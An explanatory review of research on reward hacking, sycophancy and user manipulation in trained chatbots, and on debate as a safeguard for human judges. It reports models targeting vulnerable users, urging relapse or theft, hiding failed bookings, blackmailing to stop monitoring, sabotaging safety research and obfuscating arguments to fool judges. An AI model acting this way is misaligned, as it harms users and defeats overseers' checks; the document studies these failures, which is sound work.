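Invented citations look like another example, but their cause is less clear. Naboulsi compared open models at several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Overall, fabrication rose from 4.8% in the raw models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for sources made the trained models fabricate far more. A simple scoring model that looked only at surface features of the citations scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. But Naboulsi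 had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may just have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they didn't have. To settle the question, Naboulsi would have had to change the reward during training.

### Whether mild gaming grows into something worse

Some researchers fear that a model which learns to game one score through fairly ordinary misconduct, such as flattery or false sales claims, will become less trustworthy in general. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on this, tested whether language models would tamper with their own rewards. As Wen and colleagues point out, it used rewards designed to be hacked, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would lead to such tampering.

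More recent work has focused on programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny found something similar in Llama 3.3, which they gave 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

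The cheating alone doesn't seem to explain this. When a prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that models associate cheating with bad character because of their training text, and permission weakens the association. But the permission has to come at the right time. Before other copies learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained them on some 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable. Those copies described cheating favourably but became even more misaligned once they learned to do it. Another team found no measurable benefit from permission during training, so this protection may not be reliable.

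Cheating also spreads more readily in some models than in others. In early experiments by the research group EleutherAI, described in *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models went from cheating on one coding problem to cheating on others much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. Standard tests can miss this spread. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because they were easy to cheat on. The model misbehaved in situations very different from those tasks, but it looked as well aligned as before on many standard tests.

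These later experiments mainly involve models that cheat software, and the evidence that cheating on code can lead to sabotage is much stronger than the evidence that flattering human raters does. Polite people often flatter each other, so a model may associate flattery with wrongdoing less strongly than it does cheating. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to treat the two separately. Training models to be more consistent reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, perhaps because agreeing with the user is a single simple strategy, while hacks vary from task to task. The two do overlap somewhat, since Qi and colleagues found reasoning about how to please the grader in 27% of training episodes.

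### Which results count as manipulation

Under the working definition, a system manipulates people if it reliably exploits weaknesses in their judgement because it is rewarded for doing so. The shop assistant comes closest to meeting this definition, because it took advantage of customers who couldn't check its claims and made more false claims when training rewarded customer satisfaction. A further test would be to tell the assistant that the customer is already satisfied and see whether it stops making false claims.

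Wen and colleagues' coding model also qualifies, in roughly the same minimal way as the robot hand. It exploited evaluators' reliance on a few simple tests, and training on the full tests made its errors much less misleading. Nothing suggests that it represented what the evaluators believed. The story model qualifies too, since it learned to invent evidence that convinced hurried readers, but it learned this under conditions that a competent developer would try to avoid.

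Most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't count as manipulation produced by optimising for approval, because the models showed it before anyone rewarded them for approval. The sycophancy that preference training adds is a stronger candidate, at least where raters prefer a false answer because it is well written. The invented citations are best described as persuasive errors until someone tests whether varying the reward changes them.

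In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models purely for changing people's beliefs, and misaligned behaviour increased substantially. The same model could fabricate claims through both deception and hallucination, and a reader who sees only the finished argument would have trouble telling them apart.

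## What training on user feedback and engagement has produced

Paid evaluators are expensive and users' reactions are free, so companies have good reasons to train chatbots on users' thumbs-up clicks or on how long users stay. But the model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so training on annotators' ratings can only reinforce tricks that work on annotators in general. Users tell a chatbot about their jobs, marriages and worries, and some chatbots keep notes between conversations, so training on users' reactions can also reinforce tricks that work on one kind of person. Users also tend to rate an answer immediately, before they see how its advice turns out. When a chatbot does a task for them, such as booking a flight, they may see only what it reports.

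### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does to a small Llama 3 model that had already been through safety training. They used a method called KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs. Each round had four steps:

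1. The current model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

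The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, and in the main runs they assumed that every user could be swayed.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat with someone tempted by drugs, gambling, theft or violence | Supporting what the user wanted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, show or restaurant with a tool that always fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
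| Advice on whether to try something risky for the first time | The user trying it, since the simulation gave them a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions that reveal the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-style chat, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to monitor the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

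Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the same thing happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. This is evidence against the hope that safety training would keep a model from ever trying such replies. KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in a model's answers, but small shifts towards what users wanted were enough for it to build on. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether raters would punish clumsy early lies, because the simulated users in the booking conversations couldn't see that the booking had failed, and most of the other simulated users welcomed bad advice.

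### Why it pays to target a few people

Most people seeking help with an addiction presumably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style training with a mixture of users, only some of whom gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The notes available to the model described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when the vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice.

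To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that 98% of users approve of 80% of honest replies and 10% of manipulative ones, while the other 2% approve of 30% of honest replies and 90% of manipulative ones.

| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Manipulative only with the 2% | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

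Targeting vulnerable users raises average approval by only 0.012, which a developer monitoring that average might not notice. But training responds to individual conversations, and with a vulnerable user the manipulative reply triples the approval rate.

The advantage disappears if the model often picks the wrong people. With these numbers, the model loses 0.7 by manipulating an ordinary user and gains 0.6 by manipulating a vulnerable one. Because ordinary users are much more common, mistakenly manipulating 2% of them would cancel the gain. A rare group is therefore at risk mainly when something reliably identifies its members.

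The cues a model uses to identify vulnerable users can be quite arbitrary. In one follow-up, half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in hints about the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red, but not those who liked blue, would reward harmful replies. It learned this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more cautious.

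In another follow-up, the two groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Under the invented approval rates, this behaviour would raise total approval if half of all users were vulnerable, but it would lose far more approval than it gained if only 2% were. Williams and colleagues expected both percentages to change with the share of vulnerable users.

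### Filters and safety data

Williams and colleagues tried to keep harmful conversations out of the training data by having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones. They tested a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

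In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Much of this steering got past the filter, although the filter had access to the tool's error message and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception. This also helps answer the question about intent raised earlier by the failed restaurant booking. The steering increased when training blocked the easier way to get a good rating, so it looks like a response to the reward rather than a fixed habit.

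In the therapy-style and political conversations, the vetoes failed differently. They caught most of the plainly harmful replies but let through borderline ones, and training on those was still enough to produce a model that regularly gave plainly harmful replies.

The researchers also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This made little difference to the harm in the therapy-style chats, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control.

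Two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often gave the harmful models about the same scores as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. The tests missed the problem because they don't include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. A language model could detect the cruder failures by reading conversations like those used in training, but only the developer would have access to such conversations.

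### How the model justified itself

Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy-style chats in which 10% of users were vulnerable. The model did not write out its reasoning during training, but they later asked it to do so before replying. In one test, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. When the notes about him said that he depended on the chatbot's guidance, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. It then told him to take it. When the notes instead described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model urged him not to relapse.

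The model nearly always cited the user's own good in its reasoning, even where the facts made this absurd, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The model's answers to general questions still described recommending drug use as never excusable.

The comparison between the two versions of the restaurant owner is better evidence than the model's written reasoning, because only the character notes changed and the advice reversed. Language models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces their answers, and this prompt included repeated instructions to explain motives because the model's first explanations had been vague. The original model gave good advice and training on the reward changed that, so the behaviour meets the working definition of manipulation whether or not the model had a plan.

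### What simulated users can and can't show

The researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. No real booking tool fails every time, and risky choices don't reliably turn out well within the same conversation. Real customers would also arrive at the hotel to find they had no room, which should affect their opinion of the chatbot if they are asked for feedback again.

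The researchers answer that only a small minority of users needs to give such feedback. Some evidence suggests that this minority exists. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies. Some found these replies comforting, so a preference for them isn't always a weakness.

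Feedback from real users is consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average.

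This suggests that a reward based on thumbs-up clicks would favour such conversations, though it doesn't show that any training has done so. The people who leave feedback may differ from other users. The tools also measured the potential for harm, not actual harm, because researchers rarely learn what users did next. Some users did come back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, one because "it wasn't me".

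Simulation may also understate the danger, because a model can learn to manipulate users gradually only if its training optimises over many turns. When Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect better methods to produce more harm.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

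A company may care more about whether a reply beats a competitor's than about whether a user likes it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model worked from a real product description, candidate biography or news article, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each chose between two versions. Training then reinforced the version most preferred. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

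The table gives each trained model's result against its untrained version (50% is a tie) and the share of its messages in which GPT-4o found false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
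| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, reporting the rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% as a 188.6% increase. This is correct but sounds more dramatic than the underlying numbers. For sales and elections, their abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with harms from another, so those figures don't measure a trade-off within any one trained model.

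Other harms rose too. Populist language in Qwen's campaign messages rose from 26.7% to 29.9%, and both models' posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. The false claims were often small. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78.

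Human raters also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 paired comparisons, close to the simulated result. The harms were less consistent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by personal biography, misleading sales claims and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

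It's also unclear whether the false claims helped the models win any contests. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell, so making things up isn't necessary for success. Nobody tested whether the audience would have preferred the watch case pitch without the claim about silicone. Perhaps audiences prefer vivid, specific writing, and a small model makes more things up when it writes more specifically. The simulated audience couldn't check the claims, so training didn't discourage false ones. El and Zou suggest that real customers might reduce the problem because they know more and can punish fabrication.

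### A live experiment at Meta

The best causal evidence from a real product comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a message. They do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

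| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because assignment was random, only the change in training or chance could explain the extra hearts, and chance could barely explain even the smaller increase. Helpfulness and safety scores, which came from reward models rather than users, both fell.

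Training on users' heart reactions taught the model to say "bye" too often, a textbook case of reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye for no reason, in one case at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

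Little of this is manipulation. The stray goodbyes exploited a flaw in the reward model more than in anyone's judgement, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a computer can't check the answers and users may be especially open to influence. Training on users' approval increased approval from real users but made the chatbot worse in other ways. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether its advice got worse or whether anyone's beliefs changed, so the experiment doesn't show how far users were misled.

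### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached far more people, but the causes of the model's behaviour are harder to separate. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

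Those are informed judgements by people who could see the training. But OpenAI published no comparison that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. Users' feedback also can't be the only cause of the wider problem. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders were receiving strange emails in March, weeks before this update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. However, earlier training may have had similar effects.

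The reasons testing missed the problem are clearer. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable.

Williams and colleagues' benchmarks missed the harm because they left out the relevant users. OpenAI's trial did include the relevant users, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that had just gone into the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a trial that counts their ratings will favour a flattering model, however many people take part.

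OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after release and began restoring the old version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

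### Companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of these companies, Chai, trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user had asked for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies, four in one set of tests, and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

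In live trials, using a reward model to choose the chatbot's replies lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the number of users who kept returning by more than 30%. The trials compared users who had the reward model with users who didn't, so it's reasonable to credit the reward model with the difference. The chatbot itself didn't change, as in the persuasion experiments that picked the most convincing draft. Irvine and colleagues measured engagement, and a longer conversation may be a better one. Their results don't show whether the chosen replies were more interesting or made it harder for users to leave.

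*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how AI companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four turns and said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for guilt, pressure, hints of something the user would miss, and similar tactics.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
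|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

An experiment tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When it pretended to grab their arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

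People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the pushier tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Many others replied out of politeness. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. These tactics exploit curiosity and good manners without giving people a reason to stay, so they meet the working definition's first condition, at least when the chatbot has nothing more to say.

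The second condition is that the behaviour exists because something rewards it, and the evidence for this is weak. De Freitas and colleagues show that the tactics prolong conversations, which gives companies an incentive to use them, but they don't show that training on engagement produced the tactics. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, which fits the commercial explanation, but it is only one app. Among the other five apps, Chai had the lowest rate even though it had published its method for maximising engagement, but its system may have changed since 2023. Many of the chatbots on these apps also play characters, and a model could have learned to act like a clingy lover from fiction without being rewarded for it.

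The choice of signal probably matters a great deal. Meta's model learned to say goodbye too often because users tend to send hearts at the end of conversations. Chai's simplest reward would instead discourage goodbyes, because it counts an unanswered reply as a failure and a goodbye is often the last message in a chat. A signal based on longer-term behaviour might discourage the pushier tactics, since in another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects of this kind.

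## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

When a chatbot answers an annotator or a lonely app user, nobody present gains by pointing out its mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an AI opponent that does. In this method, called debate, two AI systems compete for a human judge's verdict.

### How the game works

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Both can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself (self-play), as the program AlphaZero did at Go. After training, the debates can stop because the model only has to give its opening answer.

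Under the rules, neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that each will find honesty the best way to win. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. Suppose Alice has written a change to a program that is much too long for the judge to review. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice works through the function step by step and argues that the value is right. Bob picks out one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code, and says the library doesn't behave that way. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can now look up which version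 is in use and give a verdict without understanding the rest of the program.

That verdict is evidence about the whole program only because Bob could have attacked any part of it. If Bob is good at finding faults and his best attack fails, the other parts are probably sound too.

Counting primes shows how quickly a debate can narrow. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She has to split her total, so she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then says that half has one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the upper part. After two more rounds, she is claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Each challenge halves the range, so Bob could expose a false count of the primes up to a trillion in only about 40 challenges.

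Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge who can only check finished answers can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can supervise PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they offer it as an analogy for real systems.

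"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. A simple program judged which digit a picture showed from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the judge was much safer from deception than it would be in a debate held in words.

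### What the judge has to get right

The assumption about judges can be stated exactly. Let $H(q,x,y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts Alice's answer to question $q$ after hearing her argument $x$ and Bob's reply $y$, and 0 otherwise. A debate with one exchange works if

$$\text{Alice is right:}\quad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

$$\text{Alice is wrong:}\quad \forall x\,\exists y\; H(q,x,y)=0$$

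For an opposing debater to protect the judge, a true answer must have an argument that still convinces the judge after any reply, and every argument for a false answer must have a reply that convinces the judge to reject it. Longer debates extend this requirement to further rounds of replies. The debaters must also be able to find these arguments and replies.

The judge of a debate needs only to be right at the end, and can be wrong at every earlier stage. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge favours Bali until Alice points out that their passport won't arrive in time, and favours it again once Bob mentions a two-week express service.

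We don't know whether people meet even this standard. They tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so Alice could open with a popular falsehood and no reply would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a powerful AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. The judge's protection comes from each debater's interest in exposing the other. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the two could then agree on the same consistent lie.

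### Flaws that neither debater can find

A liar can also win if Bob never finds the reply that would defeat the argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters won by making vague statements and later picking whichever meaning suited them. One remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

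None of the remedies stopped a tactic that Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds an argument so long that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can find it. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the argument very likely rests on a false claim.

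If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Usually all 20 steps will pass, as they would in an honest argument of the same length, so the judge can't tell the two apart. An honest debater who can't locate the error can only say that there must be one somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

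Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such an argument. An expert can be justifiably confident because of long experience, yet unable to write out steps that a layperson could check.

Prover-estimator debate addresses this by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each of them is. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. If she has hidden a mistake so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she loses because she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

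Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a correct argument might have 500 independent steps and fail if any one of them is wrong. The conclusion's probability is about 61% if the estimator rates each step at 99.9%, but below 1% if it rates each at 99%, and no human judge could tell which rating was fairer. The method rejects arguments like this even when they are right.

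This is a good answer to the danger, though it gives up much of the expert knowledge that Barnes and Christiano worried about losing. It is also still mostly theoretical. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the earlier main theorem, which had defined stability wrongly. The research agenda in *Cognitive Science*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the method as untested and suggests trying it with human participants. The proof also assumes that the judge gets the small claims at the end right.

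### Mistakes that judges share

Judges can also all make the same mistake, as the robot hand's raters did. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards such blind spots. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. The case for debate in UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on both good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

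*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob, the opposing debater, overrule the judge on some questions. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then change the human answers to up to 1% of questions however he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument holds under every such change, so she can't win by relying on a few human mistakes.

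The difficulty is choosing which set of questions the 1% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the questions people ordinarily face, Bob might be able to throw out every answer that an unusual debate depends on, including the correct ones. If it is a percentage of the questions that trained debaters bring up, developers can see those questions but have no reason to assume that people answer 99% of them correctly.

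Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Where they can't, he suggested, developers could raise Bob's allowance until it interferes with useful work and then reduce it a little. Irving admitted that this isn't a great option. It would set the level of protection by how much interference developers will accept rather than by how often judges are wrong.

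Voudouris suggests juries, which help only if jurors make different mistakes. If 11 jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Debaters who look for blind spots will seek out the questions that most jurors get wrong, so adding jurors with the same biases could make the verdict worse.

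### Tests with untrained debaters

Most tests have used people or ready-made language models as debaters, without the reinforcement learning that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds. Early results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate beat consultancy, in which one debater argues to the judge unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker AI judges in this set-up, though people judged better than the models. But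 Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) found that when debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Later work suggests that debate's benefit depends on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested weak AI judges on questions with checkable answers. Debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of that work, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing. The theory depends on long exchanges that narrow to a checkable point, but these debates seem to have worked more like a second opinion.

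### Rhetoric on one side

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges more directly. In one, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), language models argued about who was guilty in four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that suspect guilty. Both worked from the same evidence and were told not to invent any. Each spoke three times, to describe the scene, make an accusation and rebut the other side.

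The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known bias. They did this for the true side and the false side, in two versions each, which produced 64 altered debates alongside the 4 originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story and earned extra money for naming the culprit.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) |
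|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Relied on the pull of what the judge heard first | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Used bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Used expert-sounding language that added nothing | 7.2 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 |

Across all four tactics, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the rhetoric, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, because few people saw each one, and there was no sign that the tactics differed in strength. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 50% of the time when the opponent did. The 8.6 points is half the gap between those two rates.

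Speaking order seemed to matter too. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story always used the same order, so differences between the four stories may explain part of this gap. If the two groups were about the same size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing.

The design probably makes the rhetoric look stronger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rhetoric and none away from it. The verbose side also gave one more reason, and a judge who responds to an extra reason isn't necessarily making a mistake. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody could point out the jargon or the false dilemma. Debate is supposed to protect the judge mainly by letting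 the opponent do this.

Pointing out the rhetoric might have helped. The 88 people who identified the side using it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The models used these tactics because the researchers told them to. The experiment therefore shows that judges of a debate can be swayed without better evidence, as premise 2 requires, but it doesn't test whether models would learn the same tactics through training.

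### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues asked whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other within a round. Judges chose a statement before and after each debate.

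| What the human judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

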